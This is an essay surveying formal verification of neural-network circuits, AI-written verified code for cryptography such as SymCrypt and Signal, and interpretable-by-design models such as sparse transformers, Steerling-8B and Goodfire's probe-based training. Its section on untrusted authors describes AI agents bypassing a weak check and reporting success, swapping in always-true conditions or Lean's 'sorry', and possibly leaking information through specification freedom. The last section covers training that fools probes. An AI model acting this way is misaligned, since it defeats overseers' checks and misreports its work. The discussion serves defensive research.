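Researchers usually check a circuit by switching off the rest of the network and running the circuit on sample inputs. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) measured how much this can miss in small image classifiers, such as those for handwritten digits and traffic signs. They checked whether a circuit's output stays close to the full network's under every small change to the sample images. Circuits chosen by sampling passed in only 9.5 to 46.5 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset.

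Their alternative feeds the same image to the full network and to a copy of the circuit, and a verifier searches for any altered image that makes the two outputs differ by more than a set amount. The method starts with the whole network and removes a part only if the verifier can rule out such an image. All the resulting circuits therefore pass this check, and they are only slightly larger than the ones found by sampling. Each took 3 to 50 minutes to find, while sampling took less than a second.

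Hadad and colleagues also explain why a circuit can contain useless parts even if removing any one of them breaks it. Suppose three parts compute the bits x₂, x₁ and x₁ again, and the circuit combines them with exclusive or. The two copies of x₁ cancel out, so the output is x₂ and would stay the same if both copies were removed. Removing only one of them gives the wrong output.

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, brought this kind of proof to language models. One task was to choose the closing quotation mark, single or double, that matches the opening one. Somani defines four properties that a circuit should have on a declared list of inputs:

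- **Equivalence:** the circuit always makes the same choice as a short reference program.
- **Invariance:** changes that are irrelevant to the task, such as different words inside the quotation marks, do not affect the choice.
- **Edge necessity:** for each connection in the circuit, there is at least one input on which deleting it changes the choice.
- **Robustness:** small changes to the numbers at the circuit's last stage do not affect the choice.

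Robustness comes down to a single inequality. The circuit gives each mark a score, which is a weighted sum of the numbers at the last stage plus a constant, and the right mark wins by some margin m. Let wᵢ be the difference between the two marks' weights for the i-th number. If every number changes by at most ε, the margin can shrink by at most ε times the sum of the |wᵢ|. The choice is therefore safe if

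m > ε × Σ|wᵢ|

With a margin of 0.6 and weight differences that add up to 40, for example, the choice is safe for any ε below 0.015.

In a model with about 8,000 weights and 128 possible inputs per task, Somani proved all four properties for circuits that close quotation marks and brackets. The next model was about the size of the smallest GPT-2, which has over a hundred million weights. Solvers work well on sums and comparisons but poorly on square roots and products of unknown quantities, both of which are common in a standard transformer. Somani therefore trained a variant with simpler operations and then removed its layer normalisation, which involves a square root. Together these changes raised the loss only slightly, from 3.134 to 3.206.

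A bigger problem was that Somani could not find a small circuit that matched the model exactly. In the bracket task, the model chooses between a square and a curly closing bracket. A circuit chosen using one set of prompts got 247 of 256 new prompts right, and the next, chosen using more prompts, got 255 of 256. The first circuit to make no mistakes, on 512 new prompts, included all 144 of the model's attention heads, and the test did not prove that it would match the model on every prompt. The quotation-mark circuit got 511 of 512 right with only 17 connections.

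Both tasks require the same algorithm, finding the opening mark and copying its type, so the difference must come from how training happened to spread the two behaviours through the network. This is a problem for extraction because a simple task can still have a tangled implementation.

### Why Somani built a new circuit

Somani concludes that at this scale "we must build the object we can verify". Attempts to find an exact small circuit in the trained model had failed, and the multiplications inside its attention heads made the formulas too hard for a solver. So Somani replaced two heads in the quotation-mark circuit with small programs that choose positions by fixed rules, then retrained the model to recover its accuracy.

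Retraining restored the right answers, but the model no longer depended on the programs. Somani saw this first in the 8,000-weight model and again in the larger one, where deleting both programs changed none of its choices. The original model already had a backup route that gave the right answer on 1,256 of 1,280 prompts when the two attention heads were deleted, so retraining only extended that route to the last 24.

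Somani then froze every weight outside the program heads and trained only weights that have no effect once the programs are deleted, so this training could not extend the backup route. The final circuit's three connections run from the input words to the first layer's ordinary neurons, from there to one program head, and from that head to the output. Somani proved all four properties for this circuit on the 1,280 prompts in 67 seconds. The model's perplexity rose from 24.7 to 25.6.

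Running all 1,280 prompts would have been enough to check the circuit's choices on them. The proofs add most for robustness, where the possible changes form a continuous range and can't all be tested one by one. Solvers are also good at finding mistakes in proposed explanations. In a separate experiment, a short program matched a quotation-mark circuit on every example in the dataset, but a solver found that their outputs differed on the three-symbol input `!"!`.

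The proofs cover only the prompts on the list, and Somani reports a prompt outside it on which the circuit fails. They also describe the circuit on its own, with all other connections set to zero. The complete model still has the backup route, and it still gets 1,256 prompts right after the programs are deleted. Editing the verified program to switch off this behaviour would therefore leave the behaviour mostly unchanged. That is harmless for quotation marks, but it would matter a great deal if the behaviour were dangerous.

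### Whether language and vision have short programs

So far, researchers have turned whole networks into programs only when the networks were small and did one exact task. In larger networks, they have worked only on parts.

| Work | Largest network with a result | What they obtained | How well it matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michaud and colleagues | Recurrent, with 7 numbers in memory | A program for the whole network | Correct on all test examples; one program proved |
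| Hara and Watanabe | At most 12 hidden neurons, used repeatedly | A formula for the whole network | Proved on every allowed input |
| Huang and colleagues | Transformer with 4 layers | A program for the whole network | At least 90 per cent of test strings |
| Hadad and colleagues | Small image classifiers | A smaller network | Proved for slight changes to chosen images |
| Somani | About the size of the smallest GPT-2 | A circuit with one program head | Proved on 1,280 prompts |
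| Hayes and colleagues | About 3 billion weights | Python for some attention patterns | Approximate |

One might object that this gap will never close, because no short program can hold a conversation or recognise a cat. A counting argument supports part of this objection. There are fewer than 2ⁿ programs shorter than n bits, so they cannot reproduce all 2ⁿ possible strings of n bits. A program that stores as many unrelated facts as a language model must therefore be long, however well it is written.

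A long program can still be checked if its facts sit in a table that people can inspect entry by entry, with a short piece of code to look them up. Judgements are harder to put in a table. Deciding whether a remark is sarcastic, or whether a blurred shape is a cat, may depend on thousands of weak clues, each with exceptions. A program that weighed them all correctly might look much like the network it was meant to replace. In one image classifier, Hadad and colleagues kept circuits of about 19 filters on average and proved that these match the full network. But each filter is still a grid of trained numbers, and nobody has a program for what it detects.

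Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to be a simple RASP program, because its training data are so varied, but they suggest that it might still contain short programs for particular tasks. They extracted a program from one small network that had learned to copy text. The program finds the previous occurrence of the current symbol and outputs whatever came after it. Other researchers have found attention heads that do the same in real language models, which is some evidence that these models do contain short programs.

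Partial extraction of this kind is most useful when the extracted code can take over a job completely. If a network has learned to check whether a payment is within a limit, people can extract the rule, prove it correct, and stop using the network for that decision. If the code stays inside the network, it can still help researchers understand a behaviour or find a fault. But Somani's backup route shows that the rest of a network can do the same job another way, so the code is a weak safeguard unless researchers also rule that out.

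Tegmark and Omohundro's plan requires more than this because it relies on networks to discover algorithms that people do not know how to write. None of the experiments on whole networks has tested that, because people already knew how to program every task involved. An AI can write code for such tasks from a specification, without anyone having to extract the algorithm from a trained network.

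## Having an AI write verified code and deploying the code

In the vericoding plan from Tegmark's November 2025 talk, *Provably Safe AI*, the most powerful networks stay in the laboratory, and people deploy only the verified programs that those networks write. Tegmark said that if the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio worked out a new way to fly a rocket to the space station, people would ask for the code and verify it rather than put Bengio on board to steer.

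The network writes down how to do a task as a program, much like a human expert might, so nobody has to decode its weights. But someone has to write a specification for each program, and the AI has to be capable enough to write code that meets it.

### A sorting program and its proof

Suppose that someone wants a program to sort lists of whole numbers. The specification puts two conditions on the output:

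- **Order:** no item is larger than the one after it.
- **Same items:** every number occurs exactly as often in the output as in the input.

An AI might respond with this program, which puts items into a sorted list one at a time:

```
insert(x, s):
    if s is empty or x <= first(s):  return x followed by s
    otherwise:  return first(s) followed by insert(x, rest(s))

sort(s):
    if s is empty:  return the empty list
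    otherwise:  return insert(first(s), sort(rest(s)))
```

Given 3, 1, 2, it first sorts 1, 2 and then moves the 3 past both of them.

The AI has to prove that sort(s) meets both conditions for every list s, a statement called the proof obligation. Most of the proof concerns a helper statement about the insert routine: if s is in order, then insert(x, s) is in order and consists of x and the items of s. This is clear when x goes at the front. Otherwise the output is first(s) followed by insert(x, rest(s)). Since rest(s) is shorter than s, the proof can assume that the helper statement holds for it, a method called induction. So insert(x, rest(s)) is in order and consists of x and the items of rest(s). None of these is smaller than first(s), because x is larger than first(s) in this case and the others came after it in an ordered list, so the whole output is in order. Using the helper statement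 once for each item proves that the sorting program is correct. The program also stops, since each call works on a shorter list.

Anyone who trusts the proof checker has to read only the two conditions, but a mistake in them can let a wrong program pass. Without the same-items condition, the empty-list program mentioned earlier would pass. Some natural substitutes for that condition are also too weak. Requiring the output to have the right length and use only numbers from the input would still allow a program to turn 3, 1, 2 into 1, 1, 1. Also requiring every input number to appear at least once would still allow it to turn 1, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 2. Even the correct specification doesn't limit running time. In the worst case, this program needs about 500 billion comparisons to sort a million items, while standard methods need about 20 million.

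### The vericoding benchmark

In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), including Tegmark, assembled 12,504 specifications to measure how often language models can write verified code. They took problems from earlier benchmarks, programming exercises and the documentation of numerical libraries, deleted any existing code and proofs, and left blanks for a model to fill. One task is binary addition, for which MIPS extracted a program from a trained network. The specification requires only that the output be a list of bits whose value is the sum of the inputs.

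After a model fills in the blanks, software looks for known ways of cheating and a verifier checks the proof. If either check fails, the model receives the error messages and tries again, with five attempts for most tasks. In Dafny, 82 per cent of the tasks were solved by at least one of nine models, compared with 44 per cent in Verus (a verifier for Rust, a language common in security software) and 27 per cent in Lean. The best single model in each language solved 67.5, 30.9 and 17.9 per cent respectively. Dafny and Verus use a solver for much of the reasoning, whereas in Lean the model has to construct the proof itself.

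The researchers also ran an easier test, in which the model gets a finished Dafny program and only has to complete the proof. Tegmark says in his talk that the score on this test rose from 68 to 96 per cent in a year. But 68 per cent is one model's score, while 96 per cent is the share of tasks that at least one of the newer models solved. The best single model scored 89 per cent, so in a fair comparison the failure rate fell from 32 to 11 per cent.

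Some of the successful solutions were verified against flawed specifications. When Bursuc and colleagues read a sample of them, they judged about 9 per cent of the specifications too weak and another 15 per cent poorly translated from another language. One task in the published benchmark is to write the insert and remove operations for a heap, a structure that returns its smallest or largest item first, and to prove that emptying it produces a sorted list. If that is the only requirement, a heap that discards everything put into it will pass, because the same-items condition is again missing.

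These scores are a poor guide to what AI can do in late 2026, because they come from 2025 models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and most of the tasks need fewer than a hundred lines of code. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a thesis, still uses the benchmark for its breadth but adds a second one that tests proofs inside an existing code library. Work on software in everyday use gives a better idea of progress.

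### Microsoft's cryptography and the Signal app

Microsoft is gradually rewriting SymCrypt, the main cryptographic library in Windows, in Rust. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) describe how they verify the new code. One tool translates the Rust code into Lean, and AI agents then prove that it does what the published cryptographic standard requires. Early in the project, a single layer of one algorithm took about six months. By September 2026, an agent could formalize, write and verify a whole additional algorithm in about a week, followed by a few days of human review. Ho and colleagues don't give a productivity figure because their tools changed during the project.

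The project covers 16,700 lines of Rust with 237,000 lines of Lean, or about 14 lines of Lean for each line of Rust. It exposed minor flaws in code that Microsoft had already deployed. The verified Rust code is generally faster than the C code it replaces. Some of the newest algorithms are experimental, and Ho and colleagues do not call them ready for production.

In the largest project so far, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports, AI agents at Google DeepMind proved key security properties of libsignal, the core library of the encrypted messaging app Signal. One property is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a user's keys today still cannot read last month's messages. People had written the library itself. According to DeepMind's account, quoted in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026), several models helped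 to draft the specifications, human experts reviewed every one, and agents wrote the proofs and picked out 1 per cent of the material for a second look by people. The project took four weeks and produced about 6.5 million lines of Lean.

Ho and colleagues have to trust the Rust compiler, but the Signal proofs apply to the machine code that a processor runs. The agents found no new flaws in that code. When the team put two old bugs back into a copy of it, the agents proved both altered versions insecure, which is good evidence that the specifications are strict enough to rule out some real bugs.

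In 2025, Tegmark said that Signal would become the first formally verified messaging app. His foundation and the developers of Lean then launched Signal Shot, which Bhargavan (2026), in *Software Verification in Lean*, describes as a challenge to the whole community. DeepMind has now done much of the hardest part, linking the protocol's security to the running code, but nobody has verified the app. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) notes that the agents analysed a small test program for one-to-one messaging rather than all of libsignal. VPNLab's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026) lists other omissions, including group chats, the phone apps, key generation and side channels (leaks through timing or power use, for example). It also quotes Chaudhuri as saying there is "a long distance to go" before the method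 can cover all software.

Cryptography is unusually well suited to this work because its programs are short, its standards are already nearly mathematical, and its failures do enough damage to justify the effort. These projects support premise 3 for software of that kind.

### What the great proofs of 2026 leave out

Machine-checked proofs in mathematics have become much cheaper and faster to produce. *DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus Solves 9 Open Erdős Problems Using Formal Verification* (2026) reports machine-checked solutions to nine of Paul Erdős's problems, some open for decades, at a few hundred dollars each. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of AI agents under one researcher wrote in 11 days. In October the company Axiom Math announced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups,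 whose human proof fills about 15,000 pages. Dozens of agents, directed by the company's staff, wrote it in 24 days and found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

After these results, the length of a proof is no longer a good reason to think that verifying a program is impractical. However, the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Mathematicians agreed on what it meant long before anyone could prove it, and it is not about the physical world.

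Software that controls a car is different. If a car travelling at speed v brakes as hard as the road allows, its stopping distance is

d = v² / (2μg)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ measures the grip between tyres and road. At 20 metres a second (72 kilometres an hour) with μ = 0.7, the car stops in about 29 metres. An AI could easily prove that a braking program stops the car within 30 metres whenever μ is at least 0.7. On ice, with μ = 0.1, the car needs about 204 metres. The proof is still valid, but it no longer applies. Only measurement can establish how much grip a road has, and cheaper proofs do nothing to make the measurement more reliable.

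### Whether smarter networks can write down more of what they know

Most tasks people use AI for have no published standard that code could be proved to meet. For these tasks, Tegmark's plan relies on a conjecture from the 2025 talk that the more intelligent a network is, the larger the fraction of its knowledge that can be extracted. He pointed out that cats can't code and that people can express a modest fraction of what they know in Python. If the conjecture holds, a system close to superintelligence would be very good at analysing its own knowledge and exporting it as provably safe code.

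The conjecture is about a ratio:

extractable share = abilities the system can turn into verified code ÷ all its abilities

The evidence in its favour mostly concerns the numerator of this fraction. Newer models complete more Dafny proofs, and agents now write verified cryptography. The Erdős results are better evidence, because an AI found something nobody knew and delivered it in a machine-checkable form. But the denominator, which counts the model's abilities, has grown too. Suppose an older model can do 40 of 100 jobs and write verified programs for 10 of them, while a newer one can do 80 and write verified programs for 16. The newer model can write verified programs for more jobs, but that is only 20 per cent of the jobs it can do, down from 25 per cent.

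Comparing cats with people also gives weak evidence, because they differ in language as well as intelligence. People who are good at something cannot always program it. Nearly everyone can recognise a friend's face, but programmers could not write rules that did it well, and reliable face recognition came from trained networks. An AI may be better than people at programming what it can do, because it can run experiments on a copy of itself.

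Experiments on extraction do not settle the matter either. In one case that Hara and Watanabe proved, a network learned to tell whether one point in a graph can reach another in at most six steps. It combined two relations it already had, for paths of up to two and up to four steps, in the opposite order from the researchers' formula. Their software still proved the network's solution equivalent to the formula. This shows on a very small scale that a proof can verify a solution that people did not write. But all the networks in the main experiment had the same 12 candidate neurons, so the experiment cannot show whether the share grows.

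Nobody appears to have run a proper test of the conjecture. Such a test would take a random sample of the jobs people use models for, and have each of several generations of models try to write a verified program for every sampled job it can do itself. If the share of those jobs for which the models succeeded stayed flat or fell as the models improved, the conjecture would be wrong. The test would also have to ban programs that contain a trained network, because otherwise any model could pass by printing its own weights along with the few lines of code that multiply them.

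The answer depends partly on what counts as knowledge. In the 2023 talk, also called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark predicted that the vast majority of a large model's parameters store facts, which people could move into separate tables like those described earlier. A proof could then show that the lookup code returns the entry stored for the capital of France, but not that the entry is correct.

Conversation, judgement and perception are likely to be the last tasks that verified code can handle, because people cannot write a full specification for them. A program that looks for tumours in scans has to agree with a biopsy, and no formula over pixels defines what the biopsy will find. A specification for a conversation can limit the length of a reply or forbid account numbers in it, but nobody can define a comforting answer to a grieving customer. An AI might write a program that does these jobs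 well, but nobody could express that as a theorem to prove.

The finished product can do without some of these abilities. An AI may need judgement to design a rocket's guidance system, or conversation to find out what the engineers want, but the guidance program itself needs neither. The same is true of payment systems, compilers and much industrial control. But a translator or tutor needs those abilities whenever someone uses it, so a network would have to keep running.

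### When nobody trusts the author

Lean checks every proof, so Ho and colleagues can leave most of the proof work to agents they don't have to trust. For the same reason, no one has to read the six million lines of Lean that a commenter on Schneier's blog asked about.

Someone still has to read the parts that the checker does not verify. The Signal proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and descriptions of how the processor behaves, or some 650 pages at 40 lines a page. An AI that helps draft those lines can introduce an error that no checker will catch, so it matters who writes and audits them. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote and proved. In that software, one encoder was correct for only one of its parameter sets, and a transposed key derivation passed every proof obligation.

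A malicious author can also exploit any choice the specification leaves open. The sorting specification allows exactly one output for each list of numbers, so the author cannot hide anything in the output. But a delivery planner that may visit ten addresses in any order has 10! = 3,628,800 acceptable outputs. Its author could use that freedom to favour one customer, or to leak about 22 bits of information with each plan (log₂(3,628,800) ≈ 21.8). Running time can leak information too. The sorting program above is much faster on a list that is already in order, so anyone who can time it learns something about the data. Ho and colleagues leave such leaks out of their proofs, and Microsoft looks for them with separate tests.

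An untrusted author may also attack the checking process. In one case from *The Prover Is the Judge*, an agent bypassed a weak check and reported success. Bursuc and colleagues had to guard against models that replaced a hard condition with one that is always true, or that used commands such as Lean's "sorry", which tells the checker to accept a statement without proof. These tricks are easy to block if the author cannot alter the specification or the checker. Chaudhuri and colleagues accept a proof only after Lean's kernel, the small core that checks each step, has compared it with the approved specification. A much more capable author might look for an error in the kernel, so it makes sense to run a second, independently written checker.

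None of this makes it safe to run the AI that writes the code. McCluskey's point about training applies here too, so a company would need other safeguards to stop the AI from breaking into nearby systems while it writes.

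## Training networks to have readable parts

When a network has to keep running, as in a translator or a tutor, developers can still try to train it so that people can read parts of it. OpenAI researchers have trained small language models in which a person can follow individual connections. Guide Labs has trained a larger model that lists the concepts behind each word it writes. Goodfire keeps the network's structure unchanged and uses readings of its internal activity to guide further training.

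### Keeping one weight in a thousand

In an ordinary transformer nearly every weight is nonzero, so each neuron reads every number in the running total that passes between layers. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, forced most of the weights to zero. After each training step they kept only the largest weights in each layer's weight matrices, and they gradually reduced the number kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. With so few connections, a neuron cannot easily share a concept with hundreds of others.

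The researchers trained these models on Python code and wrote 20 small tasks for them. Each task is a choice between two next tokens, such as a single or a double closing quotation mark. To find the circuit for a task, software searches for parts it can switch off by fixing them at their average value. It keeps the smallest set of parts that holds the loss on the task to 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 per cent for the right answer.

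The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. When Gao and colleagues switched off only the circuit, the models did the tasks badly, so the models had no full backup route of the kind that Somani found.

### A circuit with nine connections

The circuit for closing quotation marks has 12 parts and nine connections. In its first step, two neurons respond to the opening mark. One is positive for both single and double marks, so it detects that a string has begun. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so its sign records the type.

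The second step takes place in a later layer, at the point where the string should end. An attention head looks back over the text, using the first neuron to decide where to look and the second to decide what to copy. Suppose the opening mark gets a score of 6 and nine other tokens get 0. The head turns scores into percentages by taking exponentials, so the opening mark's share is

e⁶ / (e⁶ + 9) ≈ 0.98

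If the type neuron gives +1 for a double mark, −1 for a single one and 0 elsewhere, the head outputs +0.98 or −0.98. The sign determines which mark the model writes.

Understanding a second circuit allowed the researchers to predict mistakes. This circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and another compares the average with a threshold:

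signal ≈ open brackets ÷ tokens so far

Two open brackets among 80 tokens give the same average as one among 40, so the model should treat a long nested list as flat. Gao and colleagues tested this, and the complete model did leave out the second closing bracket, as did ordinary models of similar ability. They also made the sparse model close a flat list twice by putting a stray bracket in a comment above it. Because these predictions could easily have failed, they are better evidence than a description that merely sounds plausible.

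Gao and colleagues studied only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. Even in the quotation-mark circuit, the four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. The bracket circuit's main components have 283 connections, and the researchers doubt that anyone could trace that circuit without already knowing the task.

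### Whether a single weight has a meaning

Researchers who don't know in advance which task to look for can examine the weights one at a time. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) automates this. The software sets a weight to zero and records where the model's predictions change. A language model then writes short Python functions meant to pick out those places, for example by checking for a particular word before the current one.

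To test a function, the software restores the weight only in the places the function picks out and measures how much of the damage this repairs:

recovery = 1 − (loss after restoring − normal loss) / (loss without the weight − normal loss)

If removing the weight raises the loss from 1.300 to 1.310, and restoring it in the selected places lowers the loss to 1.302, the recovery is 80 per cent. A function passes if it recovers at least 75 per cent and restoring the weight everywhere else recovers at most 25 per cent. It may select no more than half of all places, since otherwise a function that always returns "yes" would recover everything.

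In Gao and colleagues' model, 35 per cent of the nonzero weights tested passed on one fresh sample of text, and 15 per cent passed a stricter test with ten more samples. The pass rate on the stricter test was 9.6 per cent for another sparse model, compared with 1.5 per cent for an ordinary model with the same architecture and 0.4 per cent for Pythia-70m, a small ordinary language model.

Sparsity therefore makes single weights much easier to describe, but about 85 per cent of the remaining weights have no reliable short description. Some may have one that the language model failed to find. Even a function that passes describes only when a weight matters, and someone would still have to work out what the weight contributes.

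### Why sparse models are expensive

Sparse models, in which most weights are zero, need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. AI chips get their speed by multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and the nonzero weights in a sparse model are too scattered to form such blocks. The chip must either multiply all the zeros as well or use its slower part. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the hardware for multiplying blocks performs about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip.

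Gao and colleagues expect better software to narrow the gap, but they do not expect even specially designed chips to close it, because wiring that can connect any number to any other takes up space that could be used for arithmetic. At the reported penalty, matching a model that cost $1 million to train would cost between $100 million and $1 billion.

Size is another obstacle. Widening a model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made it more capable and easier to read. But the researchers had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, which is fewer than the total number of weights in the smallest GPT-2. They also concede that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that can't be described simply.

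They therefore tried using a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. They trained the two together, with "bridges" that translate between the models' internal numbers at each layer. When they changed the quotation-type signal in the sparse model from double to single and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

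Gao and colleagues suggest training such a stand-in only for a narrow, important behaviour such as deception. This would save a lot of computing power, but a finding about the stand-in would apply to the original model only to the extent that the bridges translate accurately between the two.

### Naming the concepts behind each word

Steerling-8B has about eight billion weights, which makes it much closer in size to models that people use. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes how the company built the model. It is a diffusion language model, which fills in hidden words within a block of text instead of always predicting the next one. Its unusual feature is a concept bottleneck, a layer that expresses the network's result in terms of concepts before the model chooses a word. The idea comes from classifiers. For example, a bird classifier might first estimate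 wing colour and beak shape, then name the species from those estimates.

In an ordinary language model, the last layer of the transformer produces a list of numbers, h, and the output layer turns h into a score for each possible word. Steerling-8B first splits h into three parts:

h = Σ kᵢKᵢ + Σ uⱼUⱼ + ε

The first sum covers about 33,000 known concepts, with names such as "Risk and Danger". Each has a fixed direction Kᵢ and an activation kᵢ between 0 and 1. The second sum covers about 100,000 unknown concepts, which the network learns without labels during training. The residual, ε, is the part that neither sum accounts for.

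Guide Labs used other AI models to label more than a trillion tokens of training text with the known concepts. The labels say that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage but not at which word. Training therefore uses the probability that it occurs at least once:

P = 1 − (1 − k at word 1)(1 − k at word 2)…

For activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, this is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.928. The network can satisfy the label by activating the concept at a single word, so it has to learn which word.

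The output layer only multiplies and adds, so each word's score is an exact sum of contributions. Suppose "diversify" has a score of 3.9, made up of 2.0 from an investing concept, 0.5 from a risk concept, 1.0 from unknown concepts and 0.4 from the residual. Removing only the investing contribution lowers the score to exactly 1.9. In the final model, at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts contribute to any one word.

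The sum would be exact for any list of concepts, even a random one, because the residual is defined as the remainder. How much the model relies on the residual therefore matters more than whether the sum is exact. Guide Labs randomly dropped parts of the residual during training to reduce this reliance. In the final model, known and unknown concepts together account for 87.6 per cent of the total size of the contributions, but this figure does not show how much comes from named concepts.

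Guide Labs' announcement post, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that removing the residual from the model has only a small effect on several benchmarks. But when the company trained smaller models without a residual, they lost so much ability that the company decided to keep it. The residual may therefore be important to the model's abilities even if it is a small share of the total.

### What the concept layer costs

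The concept layer makes up about 4 per cent of Steerling-8B's weights, and with the same list of concepts it would be a smaller share of a larger model. To see whether it also holds back learning, Guide Labs trained models of many sizes with and without it. For each kind of model, the company fitted a curve relating the lowest loss to the computing power C:

loss = a × C^α

For diffusion models, α was −0.053 without the layer and −0.072 with it. With 100 times as much computing power, the loss would fall by about 22 per cent without the layer and 28 per cent with it. Guide Labs does not take this as evidence that models with the layer improve faster, because the smallest models were at an unusual disadvantage. In a model with ten million weights, the concept layer would account for about 89 per cent of them. The company concludes that the layer reduces performance by a small amount that does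 not change with scale.

That conclusion is plausible but relies on a long extrapolation. The largest models with a concept layer in this comparison used about 1/250 as much computing power as Steerling-8B. The best fit to them predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, but its actual loss was 2.72.

On seven benchmarks, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 per cent. Six older open models of similar size, trained with roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing power, averaged 57.8 per cent. Steerling-8B beat two of the six, but the best, OLMo 2, was 15.7 points ahead. Some of this gap must come from the difference in training, so the benchmarks cannot show exactly how much the concept layer lowers performance. They do make clear that the penalty is far smaller than the hundredfold or more that weight sparsity imposes.

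### What Steerling-8B leaves opaque

The layers that calculate the concept activations are all ordinary transformer layers, which nobody can read. Guide Labs says, "we do not claim that the entire model is human-understandable."

In one of the company's examples, a user asks whether to put all their savings into one stock, and the model recommends diversifying. The concepts that contributed most to part of the answer include "Risk and Danger", "Investing and Capital Markets" and "Small Number Representations". These topics are sensible, but much the same list could accompany advice to buy the stock, so it doesn't show how the network arrived at its recommendation.

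The model offers two other kinds of explanation, with similar limits. It can rank the words of the question by their influence on the answer, but the ranking does not show how the network used them. It can also retrieve similar passages from the training data. Guide Labs describes these passages in its announcement as the data that "drove the output", but in its technical report it claims only that they are similar and states that the method does not measure influence.

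A concept's name can also be incomplete. Guide Labs gives the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. The calculated contribution of "sports" would then be correct, but a reader would misunderstand what influenced the answer.

Researchers can test a concept's name by strengthening the concept and checking whether the text changes to match. After the main phase of training, this did not give reliable control over the text. About a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers pushed them. On a scale from 0 to 2 that combines the presence of the concept with the quality of the text, strengthening concepts scored 1.02, while asking for the concept in the prompt scored 1.16. Guide Labs then ran a further round of training, which included teaching the model to respond when concepts are strengthened, and the score for strengthening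 concepts rose to 1.15.

### Guiding what a network learns

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposes using interpretability during training to choose what a network learns from each example, which the company calls intentional design. Goodfire does not plan to write networks by hand, and the finished network need not be easier to read than an ordinary one.

A model trained on texts that solve arithmetic problems in the style of a pirate gets better at arithmetic and also starts talking like a pirate. Goodfire compares the change a training example would make to the model with the directions that represent features inside it, so a person can see which features the example would strengthen. That person could then keep the arithmetic and reject the pirate talk.

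The obvious way to do this is to delete the unwanted part of each change. If g is the change and d is a direction of length 1 that represents pirate talk, then

g_new = g − (g · d)d

has no pirate component. With g = (3, 4) and d = (1, 0), for example, g_new is (0, 4). But this eventually fails. The training texts still reward pirate talk, so later changes build it up along some other direction. Goodfire says that other algorithms avoid the problem by not working against what the data teach, though its current techniques mostly shape fairly simple behaviours. In the longer run, the company imagines a language model with a written constitution deciding what another model should learn from every example.

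Goodfire's most detailed experiment tried to reduce hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used Gemma 3, an open Google model with 12 billion weights. They relied on probes, small classifiers that estimate something about a text from a network's internal activity while it processes that text. The method has four steps:

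1. One probe finds factual claims in the model's answer, and another estimates the chance that each is false.
2. For each suspicious claim, the model chooses whether to keep, retract or correct it.
3. Further probes score the retraction or correction.
4. Training adjusts the model to produce responses that score well.

The researchers trained the probes on verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model that could search the web. Scoring most of the training run with the trained probes cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 with Gemini.

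The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58 per cent. Of every 100 hallucinations in the original model's answers, training alone removed about 10. Inserting corrections into the answer as the model wrote it fixed 13 and prevented another 35, apparently because the model wrote more cautiously after a correction. Without corrections, the trained model made as many factual claims as the original, so training had not simply taught it to say less. Its scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed.

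Most of this improvement depends on the probes continuing to run alongside the model. Adding the probes and corrections to the original model, with no extra training, reduced hallucinations by about 31 per cent. The probes caught only 56 per cent of the trained model's hallucinations, and the model handled 42 per cent of the ones they caught badly. The experiment shows that internal signals can be useful for training, but the model remains as hard to read as before.

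### Whether training teaches a network to look readable

All three approaches face some version of the objection that training toward a readable signal may spoil the signal. With probes, the problem is easy to see. A simple probe adds up internal numbers to get a total z and reports a probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

To lower p from 0.9 to 0.1, training has to move z from about 2.2 to −2.2. It could do this by making the model more truthful, or by shifting a few internal numbers and leaving the false statement unchanged. If training works backwards through the probe, calculus directly identifies which numbers to shift. The probe would then stop warning people about the false statement, and the model would be no more truthful. Goodfire agrees that simple versions of its approach fail in this way.

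The company's main answer is to run the scoring probes on a frozen copy of the original model while it reads the corrections written by the model in training. The score therefore depends only on the text, and changes to the trained model's internal activity cannot raise it unless they change the text. The model could still learn to write false corrections that score well, so Prasad and colleagues had Gemini check the results. As training went on, Gemini judged more of the corrections and retractions to be successful. The probes also ranked responses about as well when run on the trained model's own activity as on the frozen copy's.

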